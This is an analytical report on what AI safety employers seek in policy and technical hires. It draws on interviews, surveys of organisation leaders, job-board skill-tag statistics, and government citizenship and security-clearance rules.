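The research lead is a recognised expert with publications and collaborations. They can choose a method and organise a project, and they ask questions that open up new lines of research. The policy lead has worked directly with government, can get a document to the right people, and has a record of turning complicated technical research into clear memos and briefings.

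Research leads and policy leads both need a strong professional network. A research lead can ask a contact for help with an experiment. A policy lead's network includes the officials and legislative staff who make policy decisions, and without those contacts the work may never reach them.

The research lead's record is also easier for an outside employer to check. Anyone can read a published paper and ask other researchers about it. A policy memo may be confidential, and even when a law changes, a dozen people may have contributed. Employers may therefore treat government experience as evidence of ability, because they can verify that someone spent three years on a committee's staff but can't easily find out what they achieved. If so, some of the demand for government experience reflects the difficulty of judging policy work, and employers may be passing over people without that experience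 who would do the work well.

### From an evaluation result to a legislative memo

An invented example shows how these skills fit together. Suppose an evaluation team gives a model 50 hacking problems. The model solves 10 of them (20%) with basic tools and one attempt at each, and 30 (60%) with better tools and several attempts. Suppose also that a draft bill in Congress would require developers to notify the government about any model that solves at least 40%.

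The policy researcher first has to understand the result well enough to see the flaw in the bill, which sets a threshold without saying how to run the test. A developer who uses the basic tools stays below 40% and has nothing to report. The researcher also has to ask whether the 50 problems resemble real attacks and whether the difference would hold with other models, but doesn't need to be able to build the test.

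The researcher then has to judge which policy is worth having. Congress could write the exact test into law, which would be clear but would go out of date quickly. It could require developers to report the tools and attempts they used, and let government testers repeat the test in their own way. Or it could leave things as they are. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* says that leading companies already work with CAISSI voluntarily on tests before release. (CAISSI is the new name of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, the federal standards institute.) If the researcher prefers reporting plus repeat tests, they have to argue in the memo that catching weak tests justifies spending public money and delaying some releases.

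Next, the researcher has to work out who would do the testing. CAISSI is the obvious choice, but America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* points out that the center, then called CAISI, was not authorised by statute. The bill would need to authorise it or give the power to the Commerce Department. The government would also need to recruit testers. The institute puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers, and at the end of September 2026 none of CAISSI's six teams was hiring. Without money for staff, a duty to repeat tests would have little effect.

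The memo also has to reach the right office to be useful. According to 80,000 Hours, the House Judiciary subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name mostly deals with intellectual property, but a newcomer might send the memo there anyway. The House science committee oversees NIST, the Senate commerce committee handles AI research and industry standards, and the appropriations committees control funding. MATS's interviewees found this institutional knowledge missing.

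The staffer who reads it may have ten minutes and no technical training, so an opening paragraph about evaluation methods will probably lose them. It would be better to start by saying that a lock hasn't passed a test if the tester tried only one key, and then give the two scores and the wording of the amendment.

Someone then has to follow up, and this work is political engagement. ControlAI's *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (2026), a job advertisement from a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, describes a typical day that might start with emailing dozens of legislative staffers. The role focuses on Republican members of Congress and the national security community, so an applicant would need to be credible to people who may not share the group's assumptions.

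If the bill's sponsor agrees to the reporting rule but rejects repeat tests, the compromise is probably worth accepting, since outside experts could still spot a weak test from the report. If the sponsor instead drops the reporting rule and adds a government certificate for any model that scores under 40%, the certificate would give official approval to the weak tests and could leave the public worse off than no law. 80,000 Hours warns about the harm from policies that make it look as if someone is managing a risk when nobody is. Deciding which compromise to accept takes the same judgement of net value as choosing the policy.

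A large organisation could split this work between an evaluator, a lawyer and a lobbyist, so not everyone would need every skill. Someone would still have to notice that a detail of the test matters to the wording of the law, but the rare combination of skills that Clarke described may be more of a problem for small groups, where one person has to do most of the work.

### Location, citizenship and security clearance

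Policy skills don't transfer easily between countries. A reader of Clarke's post pointed out that someone highly qualified to develop policy in the UK might be badly underqualified to do it in the US or India. A machine-learning engineer who moves from London to San Francisco can use much the same methods, but a policy specialist has to learn new institutions and meet new people, and may not be eligible for the jobs.

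Federal employees in the United States must generally be US citizens or nationals, according to *Do I have to be a US citizen to apply* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring. For the competitive service, the part of the civil service that recruits by open competition, OPM traces the rule to an executive order. Agencies can make rare exceptions when they find no qualified citizen. Spending laws separately limit whom the government can pay. Those it can pay include permanent residents who are seeking citizenship and some refugees, according to the Library of Congress' *Citizenship Requirements for Federal Employment*.

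Congress is somewhat more open to non-citizens than the agencies are. The U.S. House of Representatives allows permanent residents who are seeking citizenship to take paid jobs in House offices, according to its *Positions with Other House Organizations*. Such a person could help draft an AI bill for a House committee but usually couldn't take a competitive-service job at the agency that would enforce it. 80,000 Hours says that congressional jobs are even harder to get without citizenship, and that many think tanks accept non-citizens.

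These rules cover technical posts too. Everyone employed at CAISSI must be a US citizen and must normally work in person, in Washington or San Francisco. An earlier notice for a technical post at CAISI, whose duties included producing briefings, was issued under a special hiring power for occupations in which NIST has a "severe shortage of candidates". The citizenship rule presumably makes that shortage worse.

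The UK distinguishes more sharply between technical and policy staff. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to AISI's *Careers*. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service nationality rules, for example by being a Commonwealth citizen or having indefinite leave to remain. Cabinet Office's *Civil Service recruitment* says that about 75% of civil service posts are open to citizens of Commonwealth and European Economic Area countries and the rest are for UK nationals only.

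The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 contract posts in 2027, depending on the budget. Lawyers and technology specialists alike must be EU citizens, work in Brussels, know one official EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory knowledge of a second.

The two groups differ more in required qualifications. A legal officer needs a master's degree in law and two years of relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree and three years. That experience must be in EU digital, competition or product safety law and include hands-on compliance work. For technology specialists, the European Commission lists ten kinds of expertise, from interpretability to forecasting, and requires no particular degree or number of years of experience. When the AI Office recruited policy officers in December 2024, it wanted at least three years' experience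 in EU digital policy, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024).

American employers vary more in the qualifications they want. 80,000 Hours says that senior government policy jobs often require or strongly favour a master's in policy, a law degree or a relevant PhD, and that a degree can also let someone enter government at a higher level.

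Security clearances are a different obstacle, because people can't apply for one on their own. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *FAQs*, which cover staff of government contractors, state that an employer has to start the process for someone it employs or has firmly agreed to hire. Non-citizens aren't eligible, except for limited access in rare cases. One advertisement for a biologist to lead chemical and biological testing of AI models at CAISI required a current top-secret clearance with access to restricted intelligence. A university biologist without one could not have qualified in time, so CAISI could choose only from people whom another employer had already put through the process.

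British employers can sponsor a new recruit, but security vetting may still require a period of UK residence. AISI says its lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest level 10 or more. But an advertisement for a programme manager at AISI gave five years as the normal period for the middle level of clearance. Not every role at the institute needs vetting, and *National security vetting*, the UK government's guidance, leaves the responsible department to decide what each post requires.

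Governments can also lose people who meet all of these conditions. At an August 2024 roundtable held by the think tank CSET, participants quickly agreed that plenty of technologists wanted to work for the US government, but that many dropped out because hiring was so slow. Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski (2025), in *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series*, also report an early consensus that agencies needed policy analysts, strategists and programme managers who understand AI, as well as technical staff. The discussion was about government use of AI in general, so it is better evidence about slow hiring than about AI safety in particular.

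### Technical and governance roles compared

The table compares these findings with those from technical employers. An asterisk marks a cell based on few interviews. All four governance cells have one, because Clarke, MATS and BlueDot each spoke to a small or unstated number of governance employers. The technical cells draw mostly on the two rounds of MATS interviews.

| | Technical research | Policy and governance |
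|---|---|---|
| Core skill | Choosing promising questions and running projects without constant guidance | Judging which policies are worth having and working out who must do what* |
| How people learn it | Research practice, often with a mentor | Work or placements inside government and other policy bodies* |
| Main hiring signal | Having worked with the candidate, or a trusted colleague's recommendation | Government experience, useful contacts and a record of clear memos* |
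| Scarce profile | Senior researchers who can supervise others; research managers in mid-sized organisations | People who combine technical knowledge with policy experience; policy developers who can also plan implementation* |

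## Surveys of organisation leaders

Interviews can show in detail what employers want, but surveys are better for counting how many want it. However, the main survey of AI safety leaders about their own hiring was published as a short summary without counts. The surveys with published counts covered leaders from the whole effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The movement supports a lot of AI safety work, as well as work on global health and animal welfare.

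### The 2025 survey of 38 leaders

In 2025 Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of organisations working to make advanced AI go well. They asked what sort of people the organisations would hire in the coming years, how applicants could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. Barnes reported the answers in the 80,000 Hours newsletter *Survey results*, which lists four kinds of people employers struggle to hire: great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI.

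The list contains no technical skills, and up to three of its four entries may concern governance. The European AI Office hires only EU citizens, and some governance groups want staff who understand China's AI industry. But a Mandarin speaker could also work with Chinese technical researchers, and Barnes doesn't say which jobs the respondents had in mind.

Barnes also doesn't say how many people gave each answer, so policy experience might have come up twenty times or four. The newsletter omits how many leaders received the survey, the exact questions, and how many of the 38 ran technical, governance or other organisations. The mix of employers could easily affect which needs make the list. For example, 30 of them might have run governance groups, with half naming policy experience, while the other eight ran technical groups and all named senior researchers. Policy experience would then get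 15 mentions and senior researchers eight, even though every technical employer was short of senior researchers.

Barnes didn't publish the answers about hiring plans either, so the survey adds nothing on future demand, although that was one of its topics.

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) is a second version with the same text under a new title. The newsletter describes the respondents as people running organisations, while the new title calls them hiring managers. At a nonprofit with ten staff, one person probably does both jobs, but the head of a large organisation may never see the applications that a team lead rejects.

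A later 80,000 Hours career review, on jobs that help AI safety organisations grow, refers to two talent surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker. In both, employers said they struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and director of operations. 80,000 Hours doesn't give any numbers or identify its own survey, but if it was the 2025 one, employers found management harder to hire for than policy experience.

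Respondents most often recommended that applicants take BlueDot's training courses, followed by the Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for AI policy work in Europe, and then MATS. Fellowships at GovAI, ERA:AI in Cambridge and Pivotal came next. Several respondents said that, except in technical AI research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, enough knowledge of AI safety to get hired.

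That exception is one of the survey's few direct comparisons between technical and other work. It doesn't show that policy jobs require less skill. An applicant from a ministry already has the policy skills and needs to learn about AI, which a course can teach. Someone who wants to do technical research usually has to learn how to do research too.

Respondents also advised applicants to meet people at events, especially in Washington, and to publish their work, because employers need evidence that a person can do the job. They recommended startups as a place to gain engineering or operations experience. For policy jobs, Barnes concluded that general policy experience matters but that "1–3 years is plenty" to start making a difference. Barnes's examples of such experience include legal work, building relationships, reading a lot and contributing to public consultations.

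### The 2024 Meta Coordination Forum

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has held a yearly meeting for a few dozen core members of the movement since 2016, according to the EA Forum's *Meta Coordination Forum* page. The meeting was originally called the Leaders Forum. Surveys of attendees are the longest-running source of leaders' opinions on skills.

Twenty-five attendees took part in 2024. According to Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, CEA selected people with a particular focus on decisions about effective altruism's brand and funding, and invited some because they worked in communications or fundraising. Rethink Priorities warns that the attendees may not represent the movement's decision makers or have expertise in everything the survey covered.

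Attendees rated how valuable each skill on a list would be "to recruit for across the EA movement" over the next five years, from 1 ("very low value") to 7 ("very high value"). Rethink Priorities and CEA also emailed a shorter version of the survey to roughly 100 other organisations. Only seven people replied, perhaps because many of the emails went to junk folders, and six of the seven rated the skills.

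Attendees rated leadership/strategy highest, with an average of 6.8. Government and policy expertise, people management, strategy development, and media or public engagement also scored highly. A wide range of technical skills scored lower. Generalist research, quantitative expertise, forecasting and software development were near the bottom, and philosophical training came last with 3.0, though many attendees still saw value in these skills. Attendees disagreed widely about most items but less about leadership, operations, and government and policy expertise, so the high score for policy probably didn't come from a few enthusiasts.

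The ranking's implications for AI safety are less clear. When Rethink Priorities asked how the movement should divide its money, respondents gave an average of 26.8% to AI safety, 15.7% to global health and 14.7% to farm animal welfare. Individual answers for AI safety ranged from about 5% to 45%. Someone who gave policy expertise a 7 may have been thinking of farm animal welfare laws. AI governance could need such expertise just as much, but the rating can't establish that. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek has the same doubt about the top score for leadership.

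A low rating for research could also mean that the movement already had plenty of researchers. In earlier surveys, philosophers came last or joint last, which 80,000 Hours attributed to the large number of philosophy graduates who had joined the movement. AI safety might have plenty of generalist researchers and still lack people who can run a good interpretability project.

Attendees had 30 minutes for the whole survey. One later commented that it felt rushed for such difficult questions but still gave a useful idea of the general direction. The skill ratings seem useful as a rough guide in the same way. Haste alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 6.8 to 3.0, but small differences between ratings don't mean much.

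The survey also tried to measure what a hire is worth. Attendees estimated how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first, and for leaving the post empty.

| Average compensation | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
| For hiring the second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| For leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

These figures suggest that organisations lose far more when they can't fill a post than when they hire their second choice. But individual answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and some respondents found the questions hard to understand. Rethink Priorities asked about junior and senior posts but not about policy and technical ones, so the figures can't show which kind of hire employers valued more.

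### Policy expertise in the earlier surveys

Policy expertise already ranked high in 2017 and 2018, when 80,000 Hours asked leaders which kinds of talent they would need more of, both for their own organisation and for effective altruism as a whole. In 2018, leaders were asked to look five years ahead and could pick up to six kinds of talent for each question. The counts below come from 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017, 38 respondents) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018, 37 respondents). Not everyone answered every question.

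| Type of talent | Own organisation, 2017 | Whole movement, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Whole movement, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and policy experts | 6 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Machine learning or AI expertise | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| Generalist researchers | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| Management | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |

Government and policy experts were the most common choice for the movement in both years, ahead of AI specialists, but few leaders expected to need more policy experts in their own organisations. In 2018, more than three times as many people chose policy experts for the movement as for their own organisation, compared with less than twice as many for AI expertise.

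The most likely explanation is that few respondents ran policy organisations. They came from places such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 80,000 Hours itself. 80,000 Hours couldn't tell whether respondents wanted policy experts to join governments, work for policy groups outside the movement or start new ones. The answers therefore reflect what leaders thought the movement lacked, and don't show that anyone had policy vacancies, let alone ones that were hard to fill.

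Leaders can also misjudge what other organisations need. CEA repeated the 2018 question in 2019 and got replies from 33 of the 56 people it invited. Gertler's *EA Leaders Forum* (2019) reports that policy experts were still in high demand, while operations had dropped from first place to sixth. But more respondents saw a need for operations staff in their own organisation than in the movement as a whole. Gertler suggested that respondents might wrongly think other organisations had solved the problem. Leaders with no policy staff could make the opposite mistake and overestimate the shortage elsewhere.

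When the 2019 respondents described constraints other than money and talent, they most often mentioned a lack of capacity to manage and train new people. One said that their organisation could hire more researchers if it could supervise them better. Technical employers described the same problem to MATS six years later.

A smaller survey in 2023 covered only AI safety. Justen, Base and Li, who worked at CEA, wrote to 54 experts at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research and GovAI, and 19 replied. Eleven of them did governance work and eleven did technical work, with three doing both. Experienced CEA staff knew all of them well.

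The experts said which groups they would like to see more AI safety outreach to, so their answers show whom they want to attract to the field, not whom they want to hire. Information security experts ranked first overall. Respondents who worked on governance ranked current policymakers second, with promising machine-learning PhD students and graduate policy students tied for third. Respondents who did technical work ranked information security experts and machine-learning PhD students joint first, and policymakers joint third with academics in machine learning or computer science.

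Each group slightly favoured its own field, but both wanted more policymakers and more people with technical training. Justen and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were too small for the differences to mean much. Still, the technical experts' high ranking of policymakers is better evidence about hiring needs in AI safety than the ratings from the wider movement, because these respondents all worked on AI.

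In the free-text answers about technical work, the experts mentioned senior researchers and people who could get projects done. For governance, they mentioned people with communication skills, strong networks or technical credentials. These were individual suggestions, and nobody asked the other respondents whether they agreed.

### Are the top skills management and communications?

In 2025 Chris Clay used the 2024 forum ranking to argue that training programmes focus too much on researchers. Clay observed that leadership, policy expertise and media engagement were the most valued skills, and wrote that all of the top seven related to management or communications.

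A commenter who had done a lot of hiring replied that leadership/strategy and government and policy expertise are "emphatically not management or communications". A course in writing and media work might help leaders who want better communicators, but it won't do much for those who want people who understand how a ministry makes decisions.

The wording of the survey mostly supports the commenter. Attendees rated people management separately from leadership/strategy, so anyone who wanted more managers could have said so. Strategy development was also a separate item, and it concerns what an organisation should do more than how to manage its staff. Clay has a point about the "leadership" half of the top item, since most leaders have to manage people, but a well-managed organisation can still choose the wrong projects.

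Government and policy expertise is harder to fit into Clay's categories. Policy staff communicate a lot, but they also have to understand institutions and judge proposals. Researchers have to write clearly too, but that doesn't make research a communications role.

Clay's broader observation that attendees ranked technical and generalist research skills lower is accurate, but it doesn't show that they wanted fewer researchers of every kind. Someone who studies export controls at a think tank, for example, is a researcher with government and policy expertise. The survey had no question about whether these experts should do research, draft laws or lobby for them. The ranking supports recruiting more people who know about policy, but it doesn't show how many of them should be researchers.

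### How much experience is enough?

The interviews by MATS and BlueDot showed demand for people who can work independently from the start. Barnes's one to three years of policy experience seems very little by comparison.

Most of this conflict comes from comparing different roles. BlueDot's profiles are mainly for leads in research, policy and communications, and only the engineering profile also covers people who don't lead a team. MATS mostly interviewed people about technical work, and technical research was the one area where Barnes's respondents did not think a short course would be enough. Barnes was writing about how soon someone with a policy background could start to make a difference, and a junior team member can do that.

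Years of experience are also a poor measure of independence. BlueDot says a few impressive projects can show a strong record just as well as years of professional work. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategic judgement. Many AI safety organisations have trained and promoted junior staff because they couldn't find senior people who understood their thinking.

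For example, someone with two years on the staff of a congressional committee may be able to brief other offices on an AI bill without help, but need a lot of supervision to run a think tank's research on chip exports. An employer could truthfully call them independent in the first job and too junior for the second.

Differences between respondents may also contribute. Heads of organisations in the 2025 survey might remember a recruit who did very well after two years, while a team lead might remember how much supervision that recruit needed in the first six months. Barnes and Todd haven't published answers by role or employer, so readers can't check this. Some people may have given both kinds of answer.

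The newsletter lists policy experience among the things employers struggle to find. This is puzzling if a year or two is plenty, since governments and law firms employ many people with that much experience. Employers are probably short of people who also know about AI safety and want to work on it. Barnes hints at this by telling readers with the scarce skills to learn about AI safety quickly, as the combination may be especially valuable.

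Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, was more cautious in a comment on *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (2026), a forum post about why strong candidates struggle to find jobs. Barnes wrote that applicants often have great credentials but lack the particular skills or deep knowledge of the field that a role requires. Organisations that need more people may also lack the managers to take them on. A short policy career is therefore less sure to lead to a job than the newsletter suggested.

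The European AI Office requires policy officers to have at least three years of experience, and GovAI has also called for experienced people. One to three years is probably enough for a fellowship or a first policy job, but someone who wants to lead a policy team will usually need a longer record or an unusually strong one.

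## What job advertisements ask for

An employer that advertises a job has usually set aside money for it, while a leader who says in a survey that the field needs policy experts may have no plans to hire one. There are also enough advertisements to allow counts that the interviews and surveys don't. The 80,000 Hours job board, one of the largest collections, listed 3,654 posts in AI safety and security at 540 organisations between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. A 2026 analysis counted the skills that the board had attached to these posts.

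Research was the most common skill, listed nearly twice as often as policy, which came second. Many of the research posts were also policy posts, so this ratio overstates the demand for technical researchers relative to policy staff.

### How skill tags work

80,000 Hours gives each job posting one or more skill tags, such as "research" or "policy". The tags cover only the most important skills, so a job can require skills it isn't tagged with. They are also a matter of judgement. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) says that deciding which jobs to include and how to classify them is difficult, and that 80,000 Hours is surely getting some of these decisions wrong.

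| Tag | Advertisements | Share of all 3,654 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1,571 | 43.0% |
| Policy | 890 | 24.4% |
| Software engineering | 758 | 20.7% |
| Operations | 702 | 19.2% |
| Information security | 683 | 18.7% |
| Management | 512 | 14.0% |
| Outreach | 253 | 6.9% |
| Legal | 44 | 1.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a post can have several tags. An advertisement for someone to study chip export controls, for example, might be tagged both "research" and "policy" and count in both rows. Including the rarer tags, the 3,654 posts had about 6,000 tags, so the shares add up to about 165%. Research, policy or both were tagged on 2,047 posts, or 56%. Adding the research and policy shares gives 67% because it counts posts with both tags twice.

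The board also changed its tags in mid-2024, when strategy jobs, previously included under "operations", got their own tag. The earlier operations total is therefore too high to compare with later years. The analysis estimated that about 554 posts were really for operations, assuming that the ratio of strategy to operations jobs was the same before the change, but nobody knows whether it was. The analysis doesn't mention any similar change to the research or policy tags.

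### Research posts that are also policy posts

Of the 3,654 advertisements, 414 had both the research and policy tags. They make up 46.5% of the 890 policy advertisements and 26.4% of the 1,571 research advertisements. Excluding them leaves 476 policy advertisements and 1,157 research advertisements.

The comparison between research and policy depends heavily on how these 414 posts are counted. If they all count as research, research outnumbers policy by 1,571 to 476, or more than three to one. If they all count as policy, research leads by only 30%, with 1,157 posts to 890. Neither choice is right for every post. A job writing papers on AI treaties and a job designing model tests for a regulator could both have the same two tags, though most people would call only the second technical.

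The board's tags don't show how many research posts were technical, even among the 1,157 without a policy tag. The board has no tag for machine learning, so the best signs of technical work are the tags for software engineering, on 362 research posts, and information security, on 192. Some posts may have had both, so between 362 and 554 research posts had at least one of them, which is at most 35% of research posts. Many of the others must be technical too, since a post for an interpretability researcher might get only the research tag, but so might a post for an economist who forecasts the effects of AI on wages.

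*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that figures on research hiring may include policy work, and the warning applies to at least a quarter of the research posts on this board. The legal jobs, though few, also show how much the categories overlap. Of the 44 posts with a legal tag, 27 also had the policy tag, 25 had the research tag and 19 had both. A training programme that responded to the 43% share for research by training more machine-learning engineers would be preparing people for only some of those jobs.

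### Differences between employers

The analysis also sorted some of the advertisements by type of employer. The labs were Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The nonprofit group contained 53 organisations. Academia meant any employer with a word such as "university" or "college" in its name, and public institutions included governments and the European Commission.

| Employer | Advertisements | Policy | Research | Software engineering | Information security |
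|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | 645 | 14.0% | 37.1% | 39.2% | 48.7% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 29.8% | 46.6% | 10–21% | At most 21% |
| Academia | 229 | 22.3% | 85.6% | 10–20% | 19.7% |
| Public institutions | 386 | 54.9% | 48.2% | 23.6% | At most 24% |

Four cells contain limits instead of exact figures because the analysis listed only the most common tags for each type of employer. A tag it omitted should be no more common than the ones it listed. The lower limits come from the number of posts with both the research and software engineering tags.

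Labs advertised for security skills more often than for research skills, and they posted 314 of the board's 683 security jobs. Anthropic had 253 of the 645 lab posts, but 45.5% of its posts were for security, close to the average for all the labs, so it didn't distort the result much. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* takes the figure as evidence of continuing demand for security specialists and notes that very few programmes train them.

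However, the board's rules probably increased the security share. It leaves out jobs at frontier companies that would mainly make AI more capable. After public criticism of OpenAI, it also decided to list only information security and direct safety jobs there, which would have excluded many policy jobs. If a company advertised ten security jobs, five in safety research and ten in policy, a rule like that would leave 15 on the board, and security's share of the company's listings would rise from 40% to 67%. The low policy share for labs may therefore partly reflect which lab jobs 80,000 Hours is willing to promote.

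The policy tag also seems to mean different things at different employers. In academia, 46 of the 51 policy posts (90%) had the research tag too, compared with 76 of 131 at nonprofits (58%) and 66 of 212 at public institutions (31%). Policy posts at public institutions presumably include more jobs drafting rules, running programmes or advising ministers, but the tags don't distinguish between policy development and political engagement. Some advocacy jobs may have the outreach tag instead, which appeared on 21% of nonprofit posts.

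The four types of employer cover fewer than half of all the advertisements. The other 1,954 came from organisations that the analysis didn't classify, including many small companies. 406 of those advertisements had the policy tag, so the table leaves out nearly half of the policy jobs on the board.

### The public sector without the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) placed 215 of the 386 public-sector advertisements. AISI tests frontier models itself, so it needs many more engineers than most government bodies do. Of the other 171 advertisements, 128 had the policy tag (212 minus AISI's 84) and 20 had the software engineering tag (91 minus AISI's 71).

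| Tag | All public institutions (386) | AISI (215) | All except AISI (171) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 54.9% | 39.1% | 74.9% |
| Research | 48.2% | 54.4% | 40.4% |
| Software engineering | 23.6% | 33.0% | 11.7% |

With AISI included, just over half of public-sector posts involve policy and nearly a quarter involve software engineering. Without it, the shares are three-quarters and about one in nine. Including AISI gives an accurate picture of the government jobs the board has listed, but it greatly overstates how often other government bodies look for engineers.

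The remaining 171 posts are also a mixture. Most public-sector posts were in the US and UK, with a few in Singapore, Australia, the EU institutions and EU member states. The 74.9% is an average across these governments and may not be close to the share in any one of them.

### Leadership posts

The analysis identified 349 leadership posts at 142 organisations by searching job titles for words such as "Chief", "Head", "Director" or "Founder". Of these, 52.4% had the management tag, 35.5% operations, 33.8% policy and 27.2% strategy. Only 8.6% had the research tag and 2.9% the software engineering tag. Policy was more common among leadership posts than on the board as a whole, while research was about a fifth as common. Leadership posts made up 13% of policy posts and 2% of research posts.

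Job titles probably explain some of this difference. An organisation may call the person who runs its policy work a director or head of policy, but a senior researcher is often a "research lead" or "principal scientist", titles that the search for leadership posts would miss. The board tagged 148 posts as both research and management. Only about 30 leadership posts had the research tag, so at least 118 of the 148 had titles that didn't count as leadership. The leadership figures therefore leave out most of the research managers that medium-sized technical organisations have trouble finding.

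The missing tags are also hard to interpret. Nearly half of the leadership posts had no management tag, although very few chiefs or directors manage nobody. 80,000 Hours presumably thought other skills were more important for those jobs. Similarly, a technical organisation might require its director to understand research even if the post has no research tag. The analysis concluded that getting researchers to become leaders is probably the wrong approach. The tags don't justify going that far, but they do suggest that organisations advertise many senior posts for people with policy or operations backgrounds.

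### Growth in policy listings

80,000 Hours listed an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, an increase of 67%. The number rose throughout 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025. Growth probably continued slowly after that. The 298 strategy posts listed after 1 June 2024 were 12.2% of all listings in that period, which implies about 2,440 listings by March 2026, or roughly 115 a month. The two counts may define AI jobs slightly differently, so the actual increase from 105 could be smaller or larger.

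Research was the skill that advertisements asked for most often throughout 2023 and 2024. Policy became more common after mid-2023 and remained so in 2024. Employers may well have wanted more policy staff, since the people Sam Clarke interviewed in 2023 said that demand for policy development had risen. But 80,000 Hours also moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings at about this time, as it points out, which gave its staff good reason to look harder for policy jobs. They had also become better at finding vacancies in general. Separating these explanations would require counting every job that a fixed group of employers advertised over the period.

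Nonprofits had the most listings for nearly the whole period, though companies and governments both briefly overtook them in early 2024. 80,000 Hours thinks the nonprofits' lead may be partly because it is a nonprofit itself and works closely with others, so it hears about more of their jobs. In the year to March 2025, it found fewer safety-related jobs at OpenAI and more at Google DeepMind.

Of the skills that advertisements commonly asked for, outreach appeared least often. But 80,000 Hours says many people working on AI risk think strong communicators who understand AI could be very valuable, and BlueDot concluded that the field has too little public advocacy. If they are right, the advertisements understate the need for communicators, because few organisations have created jobs for them.

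### Seniority

80,000 Hours found that most of its AI listings were for people with one to four years of experience, which it calls junior, or five to nine years, which it calls mid-career. Listings for these two groups also grew the most. Beginners and people with more experience had fewer jobs to choose from.

The June 2026 snapshot of eight organisations seems much worse for junior applicants, with only 6% of its 69 posts open to early-career applicants. Some of the difference comes from definitions. According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026), a post counts as early-career only if its title includes a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if the advertisement asks for a minimum of two years' experience or less. A job that requires three years would count as junior on the 80,000 Hours board but not as early-career in the snapshot. The snapshot also classes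 every "manager" or "lead" as senior, so it would group a programme manager with three years' experience with a chief of staff.

Many titles, such as "research engineer", do not indicate seniority, and only 11 of the 69 advertisements specified years of experience, with a median of four. The 6% therefore includes only posts that were clearly open to beginners, and employers might have accepted an outstanding graduate for some of the others. AIS Hiring Snapshot emphasises that the 6% may instead overstate the share of all hiring open to beginners, because organisations fill many senior posts without advertising them.

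AIS Hiring Snapshot contains very little information about governance hiring. Its *Coverage roster* (2026) shows that 51 of the 69 posts were at three organisations: 24 at Goodfire, an interpretability company, 15 at the Center for AI Safety and 12 at Apollo Research. AISI had six. The count left out GovAI because a program can't read its job listings, and it included no other governance research group. The snapshot therefore can't show whether beginners have a better chance in policy than in technical work.

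AIS Hiring Snapshot has an advantage over the 80,000 Hours board because it took every opening directly from the employers' hiring systems, so nobody had to decide which jobs were worth listing. But its choice of employers depended on which hiring software they used. It also looked at Anthropic's job board, which it kept separate because most jobs there aren't about safety, and found almost the same share of early-career posts there.

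### Reading the full advertisements

A skill tag reduces a job to a word or two, but the full advertisement can show what kind of research or policy work an employer wants. For *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) read advertisements for jobs that deal with the ethical and social effects of a company's AI. They searched LinkedIn, Indeed and SimplyHired every two months from March 2020 to March 2022, collected more advertisements from mailing lists and 80,000 Hours, and kept the 79 that fitted their criteria. A student tried their labelling scheme on a tenth of the advertisements and got consistent results. The lead author then labelled what each advertisement said about the employer, occupation, qualifications and skills. They also interviewed 14 people who had such jobs, for 45 to 60 minutes each.

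Rismani and Moon found two research occupations, while the 80,000 Hours board has a single research tag. Twenty-four advertisements were for technical researchers, who worked on subjects such as safety, privacy or how to explain a model's decisions. Another 14 were for researchers in law, philosophy or the social sciences, who studied policy or assessed the effects of AI systems. Only four were for policy analysts. Others were for data scientists, engineers, managers and directors.

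The advertisements also asked for combinations of skills that weren't clear from the job titles. Policy and social science researchers needed basic programming and data analysis, as well as the ability to bring different groups of people together. Some data scientists had to interpret regulations and test whether a model complied with them. The 80,000 Hours system might tag the researcher's job "research" and "policy" and the data scientist's only "data", which would omit the extra requirements. These requirements can make a job hard to fill. Interviewees said it was often "very difficult to recruit" policy and social science researchers with all the expertise that employers wanted.

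The degrees mentioned in advertisements for managers were mostly technical. All five managers Rismani and Moon interviewed had at least a master's, but most had studied non-technical subjects such as philosophy, media studies or policy. None of the advertisements for policy analysts required a particular degree, but the one analyst they interviewed was a lawyer with a master's in technology law, who considered networking a key to success. Someone who took the advertisements literally might rule themselves out of management because they had studied philosophy, and might underestimate how well qualified other applicants for a policy job could be.

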